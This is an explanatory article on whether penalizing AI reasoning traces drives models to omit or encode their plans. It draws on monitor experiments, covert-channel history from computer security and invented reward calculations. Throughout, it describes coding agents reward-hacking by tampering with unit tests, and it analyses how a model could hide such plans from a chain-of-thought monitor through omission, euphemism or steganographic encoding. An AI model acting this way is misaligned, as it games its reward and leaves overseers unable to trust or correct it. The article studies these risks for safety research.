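# Whether Penalizing Visible Reasoning Pushes AI Models Toward Covert Encodings

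## What does it mean to penalize a model's visible reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Given a mathematics problem or a broken program, such a model tries approaches in writing, checks them and corrects itself, then gives its answer or edits the file. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It is mostly in ordinary language, so people and programs can search it for signs that the model is about to do something its developers do not want. Developers can also train the model to stop writing reasoning they dislike. Such training might remove the unwanted reasoning, or it might only hide it, perhaps in a code that the model can use but its overseers cannot read.

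### Reasoning traces and monitors

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything it has written so far. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, therefore describes visible reasoning as working memory. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the network computes a token. If a calculation has too many sequential steps for one pass through the layers, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, not because it needs to. The paper distinguishes this propensity from necessity because a model can lose the tendency without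 losing the ability to do the task.

A monitor is a program or second model that reads the trace, the model's actions or both, and flags misbehavior. It can be as simple as a list of forbidden strings. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a more capable monitor, GPT-4o, which checked a newer reasoning model as it trained on coding tasks. The coding model received a partly finished code repository and had to make it pass all the unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. Sometimes it subverted the tests instead of writing working code. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the training reward in a way the developer did not intend. The trace often stated the plan outright ("Let's hack"), and a monitor that could read it caught far more reward hacking than one that saw only the actions. A model's monitorability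 is how well a monitor can predict properties such as reward hacking from what it sees. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as depending on the monitor as much as on the model.

### How a monitor's verdict enters the reward

In reinforcement learning a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network accordingly. The adjustment raises the probability of whatever led to high reward and lowers the probability of whatever led to low reward, as OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of teaching documentation, explains. DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used a version that compares attempts with one another. The model answered each question sixteen times, and each answer received an advantage:

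advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. In the simplest setup, the only reward is the task reward, which depends only on the result, such as whether the code passes its tests. Nobody grades the trace, but training still reinforces any trace that tends to precede a good result.

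A trace penalty changes that. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought*, write the new reward as

total reward = task reward − trace penalty

where the penalty grows when a monitor finds unwanted content in the trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, train one of their models on the sum of a task reward and a monitor reward, which is the same arrangement with the sign turned round.

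Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at one task. It repairs the code in the first and fails to in the second. In the third, it writes that it will tamper with the tests, and does so. In the fourth, it tampers with them without writing anything about it. The task rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the three passing attempts each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. A penalty of 1 wherever the monitor finds talk of tampering changes the rewards to 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages to +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes announced tampering less likely, but reinforces unannounced tampering exactly as much as the honest repair.

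A real model may learn to stop tampering or to stop mentioning it, and the calculation does not show which. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including both the reasoning trace and the edit, so the penalty discourages the tampering as well as the words that describe it.

Rewards that depend on the trace are not unusual, and most have benign purposes. An early DeepSeek model mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the share of words in the target language, even though this slightly lowered performance. The company also scored harmlessness on the reasoning and the final summary together, but scored helpfulness on the summary alone to interfere less with the reasoning.

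### Why developers want clean traces

Developers are held responsible for the contents of reasoning traces that users can see. Korbak and colleagues warn that showing traces could create strong pressure to make them "look safe" for legal and reputational reasons, so they do not recommend for or against showing them. OpenAI faced this problem with o1, its first reasoning model, and explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it would hide the raw traces and show a summary written by the model. It wanted to keep the option of monitoring the traces and believed this ruled out training them to comply with content policies or please users. It did not want to show users traces without that training, and it also cited competitive advantage.

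A more concrete complaint is that reasoning traces can expose private data. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) had models act as personal assistants with access to invented user profiles, and told them to write placeholders in the trace instead of details such as names, ages and health conditions. Most of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in fewer than 1% of their traces, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 5%. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of traces contained private data. Hiding the trace gives only weak protection, because a simple instruction planted in the prompt extracted data from the reasoning, beyond what the same attack got from the prompt itself, in about a quarter of cases. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found a similar problem with protected records about third parties, which appeared in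 the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies. Telling the models not to repeat personal data made no significant difference. When instructions fail like this, a penalty during training is the natural next step.

Another reason to penalize visible reasoning is the hope that fewer bad thoughts will mean fewer bad acts. If a monitor can recognize a plan to cheat, its verdict might be used to train the cheating away. The forum essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for being open to this, since all alignment training rewards some stand-in for good behavior, such as whether an answer looks good to a judge, and it is not obvious that a stand-in drawn from the model's reasoning should be off limits. The essay also quotes the standard objection, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2022, that training against a detector of bad thoughts favors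 both better thoughts and bad thoughts that the detector misses. It tentatively supports using some detectors in training and keeping others back for evaluation.

The last motive is to save time and computing power, which gives developers reason to reward short traces. Reasoning tokens also cost customers money, and the programmer Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that o1's customers could not see the reasoning tokens they paid for. A length penalty is related to the trace penalty but targets no particular content. Even so, OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the pressures that could lead models to write out less of their reasoning.

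### Six responses to a penalty

The coding agent used to write out a plan to tamper with its tests. A penalty on any mention of that plan can change the agent's behavior in at least six ways.

| Response | What the trace now contains | Do its words carry the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Work on the actual bug | There is no plan |
| Rewording | The plan in milder language, such as "adjust the expected values" | Yes, openly |
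| Omission | Remarks about the bug and nothing about the tests | No |
| Silent reasoning | Text whose exact words are unimportant, while the network works out the plan internally | No |
| Encoded reasoning | The plan, step by step, in substitute symbols that look odd but do not trip the monitor | Yes, in code |
| Steganographic reasoning | Apparently ordinary debugging, with the plan worked out step by step inside it | Yes, in disguise |

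The agent actually stops tampering with the tests in only one of these six cases. The monitor can give a clean report in the other five too, so someone has to look at the edit to tell whether the agent stopped. A model can also respond in more than one way. In OpenAI's experiment, the penalized agent cheated less often than before, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

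A model can omit something from its visible reasoning without doing much silent reasoning, which is work that takes place outside the text. Disabling a test, for example, can be a one-line edit that needs hardly any thought, so an agent can leave it out of the trace without doing much computation elsewhere. An agent that left out a long sabotage with many dependent steps would have to carry all of those steps internally, which Skaf and colleagues call internalized reasoning. Internalized reasoning can also come about by design, without a penalty. Semafor, in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026), reported in September that OpenAI's Astra does more of its thinking beyond human oversight than earlier models did.

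*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) gives the clearest definitions for the last two rows of the table. Encoded reasoning is illegible and is not disguised as innocent text. In steganographic reasoning, the model works on one topic in text that appears to be about another. The paper distinguishes both from steganographic messaging, in which a model hides information it already has and computes nothing in the hidden format. For example, an agent that had finished its plan and slipped a marker into a comment for a later reader would be messaging. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Skaf and colleagues use "steganographic" for what Schulz and colleagues call encoded, so two papers that both report "steganography" may have found quite different abilities. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody had observed steganographic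 reasoning in a production model as of September 2026.

A code matters only if the model depends on it. Skaf and colleagues call a trace load-bearing when the model uses specific tokens in it to solve the task, which can be tested by altering those tokens and seeing whether the result changes. Green and colleagues ran a similar test on private data. They let each model finish reasoning, replaced the private details in the trace with placeholders, and had the model answer from the altered text. Usefulness dropped by about eight percentage points on average, so most of the models had made some use of the details. The placeholders had no effect on the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and another model, QwQ, because both went back to the prompt for the data and did not need the many private details in their traces.

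### Hidden from whom?

Whether reasoning counts as hidden depends on the monitor. A filter that blocks the phrase "skip the tests" will pass "adjust the expected values", but a language model reading the same line would probably flag it, and a monitor that sees the edit itself hardly needs the reasoning trace. Skaf and colleagues therefore define hidden reasoning only with respect to a given monitor. OpenAI likewise notes that its agent could hide its intent without being caught only because the monitor in that experiment saw the trace and not the actions.

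Anwar and colleagues formalize this by splitting a monitor's error into two parts. The information gap measures how far the monitor's prediction of the agent's behavior, given the trace, differs from how the agent tends to behave. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges an output even when given that output. For example, it may predict that the agent will loosen a test but not classify that as tampering. If ε is the sum of the two, the monitor's accuracy differs from that of an ideal monitor by at most √(2ε). A code widens the information gap, but the gap is zero if the agent's own model is used to predict its outputs, because the same network makes the prediction and acts on the trace. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that the best monitor for a model trained to write steganographic traces was the model itself.

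A trace can mislead without containing a code. Suppose an agent loosens a test because training rewarded doing so, but its trace attributes the change to an ambiguous specification. That explanation is unfaithful, and decoding it would not reveal the real reason. Korbak and colleagues point out that traces are incomplete with or without a penalty, because part of the model's computation is never written out.

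A bound from Anwar and colleagues separates an agent that omits its plan from the trace from one that encodes it. Let *I* be the mutual information between the trace and the tampering, given the prompt, which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about whether the agent tampers. An ideal monitor that reads the trace as well as the prompt gains between zero and √(2*I*) in accuracy. If the agent has left out everything that bears on the tampering, *I* is zero and no monitor gains anything from the trace, so an overseer has to look at the edit or inside the network. If the agent writes in a code that tracks its plan, *I* is above zero and a better monitor may recover what the current one misses. The trace then acts as what computer security calls a covert channel, a path that carries information though it wasn't meant for communication.

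## What did computer security learn from trying to confine programs?

The term "covert channel" goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), a three-page paper by Lampson, a researcher at Xerox. It considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, which Lampson called a service, on confidential data. The service may not do what its owner advertised, or it may pass the customer's data back to its owner. The customer can point to wrong outputs as evidence of bad work, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He required that no confined program be able to leak, but not that every program still work under confinement.

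### Lampson's leaks and rules

Lampson listed seven possible leaks, four of them straightforward. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, write it to a temporary file that the owner reads while it still exists, or send it as a message to another program. In a fifth leak, the service encodes data in the amount it charges, since its owner has to get a copy of the bill. A strict format for bills can only reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

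Lampson credited the last two examples to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. One relies on file locks. Some operating systems do not let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service can therefore hold a file open to mean 1 and leave it closed to mean 0, and the owner's program can find out which by trying to open the file itself. With three files, the two programs can exchange a stream of bits:

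1. The service sets the first file to the bit it is sending, then opens the second file to signal that the bit is ready.
2. The owner's program notices the signal, tests the first file, records the bit and opens the third file to acknowledge it.
3. The service closes the second file, the owner's program closes the third, and they begin again with the next bit.

The contents of the files never change. An access rule that looks only at contents would miss the whole exchange.

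The other example uses the load on the computer. The service switches between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which changes how quickly the machine responds to everyone else, and the owner's program can measure the difference. Other people's work adds noise, but Lampson pointed out that codes from information theory can get a message through as long as the effect is not zero, though a smaller effect makes the channel slower.

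He sorted the leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels use anything that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, and he counted the file lock among them. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, have a proper purpose, but the service adds extra information to them. Covert channels, such as the load on the system, were never meant to carry information.

Cutting off all contact with other programs would stop the leaks if the service also kept no memory between calls. Lampson called this total isolation and thought it impractical, since even a request to the operating system can leak something. He proposed instead to trust the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages all other programs, and to confine any untrusted program that the service calls. The supervisor then has to block every channel through which data could leak.

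Lampson proposed two rules for legitimate and covert channels. Under masking, the customer determines everything that the service puts into these channels. Even a bill can follow this rule if it works like a purchase order, where the customer states the price and the vendor can turn the order down. Under enforcement, the supervisor makes sure that the service's effect on the system matches what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the service down or adding unneeded disk operations. Lampson acknowledged that enforcement could take a lot of resources. A less demanding option, for a customer who could tolerate some leakage, was to limit the capacity of the covert channels. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

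### Why timing channels are costly to close

Two years later, in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Lipner (1975) argued that an operating system could close storage channels by applying a formal security policy to everything a borrowed program writes. Timing channels were more difficult to close because a program can vary its use of the machine, and its author can notice the variation since both have some way to tell the time.

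Lipner suggested giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. If other programs slow it down, its clock slows down too, so the program can't detect the delay. But *The Confinement Problem*, a review of the field by Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013), notes that the people who use the programs still have a sense of real time outside the computer. The scheme also uses a lot of computing time. *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, gives Lipner's conclusion that closing these channels seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". He thought closing them might be impossible where programs share physical hardware.

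*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes a covert channel that uses the processor itself. The sender runs at an agreed moment to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0. The receiver tries to run at the same moment and finds the processor busy or free. Computers with several processors have similar channels, because the processors compete for the same memory. An operating system can make those channels harmless by running programs at the same time only if they have the same security level, but this leaves all but one of the processors idle when every waiting program has a different level.

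Crowell and colleagues discuss HiStar, a later experimental operating system that controls the flow of information down to the level of memory and threads. It removes the obvious storage-based covert channels but still has timing channels. Forty years after Lampson's paper, they considered the confinement problem far from solved.

Examining the programs is better than trying to close every channel, according to an account on Multicians, a website of recollections about the Multics operating system. On this view, the danger comes from Trojan horses, programs with hidden malicious functions. If a site runs only programs that its staff have examined and certified as benign, an open timing channel does little harm because nothing on the machine uses it.

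### Kemmerer's matrix

Lampson found his channels by thinking of examples. In 1983 Richard Kemmerer published a more systematic method, the shared resource matrix. It lists the attributes of every resource that programs share and records which operations read or modify each attribute.

Suppose the service and its owner's program run on a small system with five operations. Both programs may use all five, except that the owner's program may not read files written by the service. The system shows the free disk space on a status page that everyone can view, and updates the page after each write.

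| Attribute | Open file | Close file | Read file | Write file | View status page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | | | R | M | |
| File lock | R, M | M | | | |
| Free disk space | | | | R, M | (R) |
| Status page | | | | M | R |

Opening a file reads the lock, because the operation fails if another program already has the file open. Writing reads the free space, because it fails when the disk is full. The entry in parentheses is an indirect reading, because the number on the status page depends on the free space, and anyone who views the page therefore learns about the free space. Kemmerer's method requires the analyst to fill in all indirect entries before going on.

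An attribute can carry a message only if one program can modify it and another can read it. All four rows contain both letters, so the analyst has to compare each with the security policy. The analyst eliminates the file contents because the policy bars the owner's program from reading what the service writes. The lock, the free space and the status page remain as potential channels. In Gligor's account, the analyst also eliminates channels that the policy allows, that yield no useful information, or whose sender and receiver are the same process.

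A potential channel may be useless in practice, so the analyst has to find a realistic way to exploit it. This step matters because methods for finding channels can raise many false alarms. Gligor reports that an automated tool traced the flow of information through the specification of a secure system called SCOMP and flagged 68 flows, of which only 14 caused covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false.

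Analysts can also miss channels. Gligor compared a matrix built from a system's reference manuals with an automated analysis of its source code, and found that the matrix omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable. Analyzing one system's source code by hand took two programmer-years. Even then, according to Crowell and colleagues, Kemmerer's method gives better assurance but no guarantee.

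Kemmerer also redefined "covert channel". Lampson had classed the file lock as a storage channel, distinct from a covert one, but Kemmerer called any channel covert if it uses something other than ordinary data objects. Locks, "device busy" flags and timing all qualify.

### The Orange Book procedure

The US Department of Defense turned this research into a procedure in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book, which appeared in 1983 and became a department standard in December 1985. For the higher security ratings, developers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each one they found. They also had to document how they had restricted the channels and the tradeoffs involved. The Orange Book's section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a covert channel as any communication channel that a process can exploit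 to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy.

In a guide that the National Computer Security Center published to explain these requirements, Gligor calculates the bandwidth of a channel in Secure Xenix, a Unix-like system. The system has a table with room for a limited number of file entries. The sender either fills the table or leaves a place free, and the receiver then tries to open a file, which fails if the table is full. On average, setting a bit takes 3.05 milliseconds, and reading it and preparing for the next one takes 12.1 milliseconds. The computer also has to switch between the two programs twice, which takes 3 milliseconds each time.

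bandwidth = 1 ÷ (0.00305 + 0.0121 + 0.006) seconds ≈ 47 bits per second

This is deliberately a worst case. It assumes that no other program is running, the channel has no noise, and the two programs lose no time synchronizing.

Once developers know the channel's bandwidth, they can close the channel, slow it down or audit its use. Closing it usually means programs stop sharing the resource. For example, each security level might get a fixed portion of memory, although some of that memory may go unused.

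Developers can slow a channel by adding noise or delay. Many systems number new processes consecutively, so a program can detect from the numbers whether another program has started a process. This leaks between 10 and 500 bits per second in most systems, and assigning the numbers at random makes the rate negligible with almost no effect on performance. Fuzzy time, which makes timing information less precise for every program, reduced one system's performance by 5% to 6%. Delays can also have little effect on performance if developers put them in operations that ordinary programs rarely trigger, such as returning the error message for a full table.

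Auditing leaves the channel open and records its use to deter covert senders. But an honest program and a covert sender may use the same operation, so an auditor often cannot tell from the record which of them used it. The auditor also generally cannot recover the message, since the sender may have encrypted it, or even tell a message from noise.

The guideline's thresholds for bandwidth look exact:

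| Rate | Treatment in the guideline | Leak in one day |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 bits per second | "High", and out of place in a system that claims to be secure | More than 8.64 million bits, or about 1.08 megabytes |
| Less than 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most environments | Less than 86,400 bits, or 10,800 bytes |
| More than 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit use of the channel where possible | More than 8,640 bits, or 1,080 bytes |

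At one byte per character, a channel of 1 bit per second leaks about 1,800 English words a day. The threshold of 100 bits per second came from the approximate speed of many computer terminals at the time, and the threshold of 1 bit per second came from the difficulty of reducing leaks further. Gligor writes that the lower limits, of 1 bit and a tenth of a bit per second, "are not justified based on any specific policy". He argues that the right limit depends on what is being kept secret.

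The acceptable leak rates in Gligor's examples differ widely. A system that processes 10,000 classified satellite images could tolerate a channel of 10,000 bits per second, because an hour's leakage would release only 18 images, less than 0.2% of the total. But a 64-bit encryption key that is valid for an eight-hour session would leak completely in under eleven minutes at a tenth of a bit per second. For this case, Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, which is 1/500 of the rate that the guideline accepts in most environments.

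Security rules can also create channels. In Unix, a user cannot remove a directory that contains files. Suppose a program with access to secret data adds a file to a directory or removes one, and a program without such access then tries to delete the directory. The second program learns whether the directory was empty by whether it gets an error message, and so receives one bit. Multics allowed users to remove nonempty directories, so it did not have this channel. Millen (1987) likewise observes that error messages denying access to an object are a source of information.

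### The reasoning trace as a shared resource

Lampson's model can be applied to the coding agent that tampers with its tests. The agent's network at an early token is the sender, the same network at a later token is the receiver, and the reasoning trace is the resource they share. The policy is that the monitor should be able to read anything in the trace that bears on the tampering. A code violates this policy if it carries the plan from early tokens to later ones without the monitor recognizing the plan.

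The trace is a much better channel than a file lock. Later tokens depend on the exact words before them, so there is no noise unless somebody alters the text. The words stay in order, so the sender and receiver don't need two extra files to stay synchronized, as they do with file locks. They also use the same network weights, so both have any convention that training has put into those weights, whereas Lampson's service and its owner's program worked together only because somebody had written them to.

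In Lampson's terms, however, the trace is a legitimate channel, because it is meant to carry reasoning. A code would add hidden information to it, as the service did with the bill. Gustavus Simmons later studied a similar case, the prisoners' problem, in which two inmates plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. The Orange Book's definition fits a coded trace better, because it depends on whether the transfer violates a policy, not on the channel's purpose.

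Under Kemmerer's method, a matrix for the coding agent would have rows for the words of the trace, the files and code comments that the agent can write and later reread, and the internal states that the network keeps from earlier tokens. A monitor that reads only the trace covers only the first of these. The internal states can't replace the words in work with many dependent steps, but they may be enough for a short plan.

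Some of the old difficulties carry over with little change. An auditor who finds that the agent wrote "check" in one place and "verify" in another has the same problem as Gligor's auditor, because both words have innocent uses. Like the Unix rule about directories, a trace penalty can also create a channel that did not exist before, because an agent doesn't need a code if it is allowed to write its plan openly.

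Just as Lampson's supervisor could slow a covert channel by adding pointless disk operations to obscure the signal, a developer could also have a second model reword the reasoning trace before the agent reads it back. This works only if the rewording preserves the agent's legitimate reasoning better than it preserves the hidden code.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Kemmerer's method would discard the reasoning trace. It sets aside any channel whose sender and receiver are the same process, because a program that passes information to itself has leaked nothing, and a model that writes to itself in code fits that description. The code is a problem because the developer has assigned an outside monitor to read the trace. Lampson's customer wanted to keep certain information from getting out, whereas the developer of a reasoning model wants information to come out in a form that somebody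 can check.

The classic problem also assumes that somebody wrote the service to steal data and chose a code that the receiving program would understand. Reinforcement learning could produce a code without anyone intending it. If an odd choice of words happens to keep a useful plan in the trace while lowering the penalty, training can reinforce it, and over many rounds it might become a convention. Certification is therefore harder than it was for the Multics engineers, because there may be no malicious function to find, and a network's weights do not come with readable source code to search.

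A bandwidth estimate also means something different when nobody designs the code. Gligor could reasonably assume an efficient code and perfect cooperation between sender and receiver, because a competent spy would arrange both. Training can reinforce a code only after the model happens to produce one. A calculation of how much information a reasoning trace could carry is therefore an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the trace remains a potential channel in Gligor's sense until an experiment shows a model using it.

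A developer also cannot close this channel by removing the shared resource. Operating systems could divide their memory between security levels, wasting some of it, but a model that needs its trace to solve a problem cannot do without it. An acceptable limit is also hard to set. Suppose a model writes fifty tokens a second and, once in every fifty tokens, can choose freely between two equally natural phrases. Those choices could carry 1 bit per second, the level that the Orange Book accepted in most environments. Yet a single bit is enough to signal to a later step whether to tamper with the tests. As with the encryption key, the limit depends on how much information would do harm, and a decision to cheat can take far fewer bits than a key.

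A more basic difference is that a covert channel carries information the sender already has. The service holds the customer's data before it touches the first file lock, and the receiver only has to record the bits. This corresponds to steganographic messaging as Schulz and colleagues define it. In encoded or steganographic reasoning, the model has not yet computed the result when it starts writing, so each coded step has to give it something it can use to compute the next one.

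A sabotage plan might depend on ten calculations, each using the previous result. Even if a trace has ample room to hide all ten results, the model still has to decode each one, compute the next and encode it, while producing text that passes the monitor. Capacity theorems cover only how much information the trace can hide. A low capacity would therefore rule out elaborate hidden reasoning that depends on the text, but a high capacity does not show that a model can do such reasoning.

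Finally, the harm in Lampson's problem is complete once the owner has the data, whereas a coded trace harms nobody until the agent acts on it. Covert channels can also threaten a system's integrity, and Gligor's guide gives an example that is closer to the coded trace. An untrusted user sends instructions through a covert channel to a Trojan horse in a check-printing program, which then pays people it should not pay. As with a coded trace, the damage comes from what a program does with hidden information, but the instructions come from an outsider rather than from the program's own earlier work.

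Tampering with tests is even closer to the other harm Lampson lists, a service that does not perform as advertised. He set that problem aside because he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, but he noted that the customer at least keeps the faulty output as evidence. The coding agent's edit to the tests is the same kind of evidence, whatever its trace contains.

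## Why might a penalty on words lead a model to hide its reasoning?

Penalizing a model's visible reasoning lowers the reward for cheating openly, but the model won't necessarily switch to honest work. Its behavior also depends on how much reward other ways of cheating earn, including those the monitor rarely notices.

### An invented example

Suppose a coding agent gets a task reward of 1 when its code passes the tests, and loses 0.8 when the monitor flags its trace. The average reward for each approach is then

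expected reward = chance of passing − 0.8 × chance of a flag

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the monitor never flags honest work.

| Approach | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Open cheating | 90% | 95% | 0.14 |
| Cheating with omission | 85% | 5% | 0.81 |
| Cheating with encoded reasoning | 70% | 10% | 0.62 |

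Without a penalty, open cheating would earn the highest reward, 0.90. The penalty makes open cheating less rewarding than honest work, but it barely lowers the reward for an agent that cheats and leaves its plan out of the trace. Encoded reasoning also earns more than honest work. It earns less than omission because the agent sometimes makes mistakes in its own code, so an agent that can cheat without writing anything down gains nothing from encoding its reasoning.

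A harsher penalty would not help much. Omission yields more reward than open cheating once the penalty exceeds about 0.06, but honest work yields more reward than omission only when the penalty exceeds 11, because the monitor catches omission so rarely.

Fixing the tests so that tampering no longer earns the task reward has a much larger effect. Open cheating then earns −0.76, omission −0.04 and encoded reasoning −0.08. Honest work still earns 0.30, the most of the four, and would earn the most even without any penalty.

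Suppose tampering works again but takes many dependent steps, so an agent that leaves those steps out of its trace succeeds only 35% of the time. Omission then earns 0.31, about the same as honest work, while encoded reasoning earns the most, at 0.62. Encoded reasoning would earn less than omission if a better monitor flagged it more than about 49% of the time.

A penalty therefore favors a code only if cheating still earns more than not cheating, the agent has to write down its reasoning to cheat, and the monitor misses the code. The monitor also has to be fairly good at catching mild rewording. If it flagged euphemisms only 10% of the time, an agent could write its plan in them, succeed as often as an agent that cheats openly, and earn 0.82 without a code.

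*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026), proposes a related test that developers can apply before training. Developers separate the reward for the output from the reward for the trace, then check whether any text could earn a high trace reward while accurately describing the computation that the output reward requires. A rule that the model must write in capitals passes this test, because the model could still announce its cheating in capitals. A penalty on talk of cheating fails if the output reward favors cheating, and the two rewards then conflict.

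They tried this on two tasks, inserting backdoors into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. The test does not predict whether a model will omit its reasoning or encode it, which depends on how much of the work the model has to write down.

### Why hard tasks need written steps

A transformer can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but it needs its reasoning trace as working memory when a task has more dependent steps than one pass through its layers can handle.

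In a shell game that Schulz and colleagues use as an example, a ball starts under one of five cups, and the model has to say where it ends up after a series of moves rearranges the cups. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a given transformer can track the ball internally for only a limited number of moves, so in longer games it has to write down intermediate positions. Some other tasks look sequential but can be done in parallel. For example, a model can process a whole list of numbers at once if it only has to report whether their total is odd or even.

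*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that, without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. With *T* written steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with *T* gates can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but it gains much more on sequential problems if the number grows in proportion to the length.

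These theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer and give no figure for a particular model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) supply one in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out between one readable piece of text and the next, where each operation combines at most two numbers. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

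For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper limits on depth of 4,490 elementary operations for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high. Because these operations are not steps in a plan, a developer cannot tell from the figures which cheats an agent would have to write out.

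Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different count and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the network and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the width adds only four operations per layer. Depth has grown slowly in recent years, and no open model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

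A different design could change this quickly. Some experimental models pass internal states instead of words from one reasoning step to the next, which multiplies the depth by the number of such steps. Such a model could work out a long plan without writing any of it down. In the invented example, omission would then succeed more often, and the agent would have less use for a code.

Even with today's model designs, a hard task does not guarantee an informative reasoning trace. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model may write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

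In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, the technical paper on OpenAI's experiments with coding agents, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) think complex cheats may be much harder to carry out without explicit reasoning. They expect that to change as larger models do more computation per token.

### Why training may never find a code

Reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an approach that the model never tries, even if that approach has the highest expected reward. Suppose that, by chance, one attempt in a hundred leaves the plan out of the trace and one in a million uses a workable code. With sixteen attempts at each question, the model would leave out the plan at least once on about one question in seven, and use a code on about one in 62,500. Training could therefore reinforce omission thousands of times before the model first used a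 code.

The model might not find a code even when omission rarely works. In the version of the example with many dependent steps, encoded reasoning gets twice the reward of anything else. But a model that never finds it will either work honestly, for an average reward of 0.30, or try a cheat that usually fails, for an average of 0.31. A penalty could then reduce cheating because the model has not discovered encoded reasoning.

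A code is hard for a model to discover by chance because the model has to be able to read it as well as write it. Baker and colleagues explain that plain language has an advantage because the model learns from human text before reinforcement learning starts. In that text, a remark about skipping some of the tests makes it more likely that the writer will go on to skip them, so plain words already influence what the model does next. An arbitrary symbol has no such influence the first time it appears, so it doesn't help the model cheat and earns no extra reward. Abbreviations and near-synonyms are easier to find because the model can already interpret them from context.

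The form of the penalty also affects whether a model learns to encode its reasoning. If the monitor subtracts the full 0.8 for any mention of the plan, an agent that encodes nine steps out of ten gains nothing. If the penalty grows with each forbidden word, every substitution raises the reward slightly, and training can build up a code gradually. Skaf and colleagues used the second kind of penalty and introduced their lists of forbidden words in stages, yet in one of their tasks only one training run in three produced a code.

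Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add to what a model could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the trained models it studied stayed within the limits of their base models, the same models before reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school math problems that a small model got wrong before this training and right afterward. The base model solved 23.5% of them on average in a single random attempt, but with 64 attempts at each, it solved all 29 at least once. The training had mostly increased how often the model reached solutions it could already produce. The paper also found that longer training can modestly improve reasoning itself.

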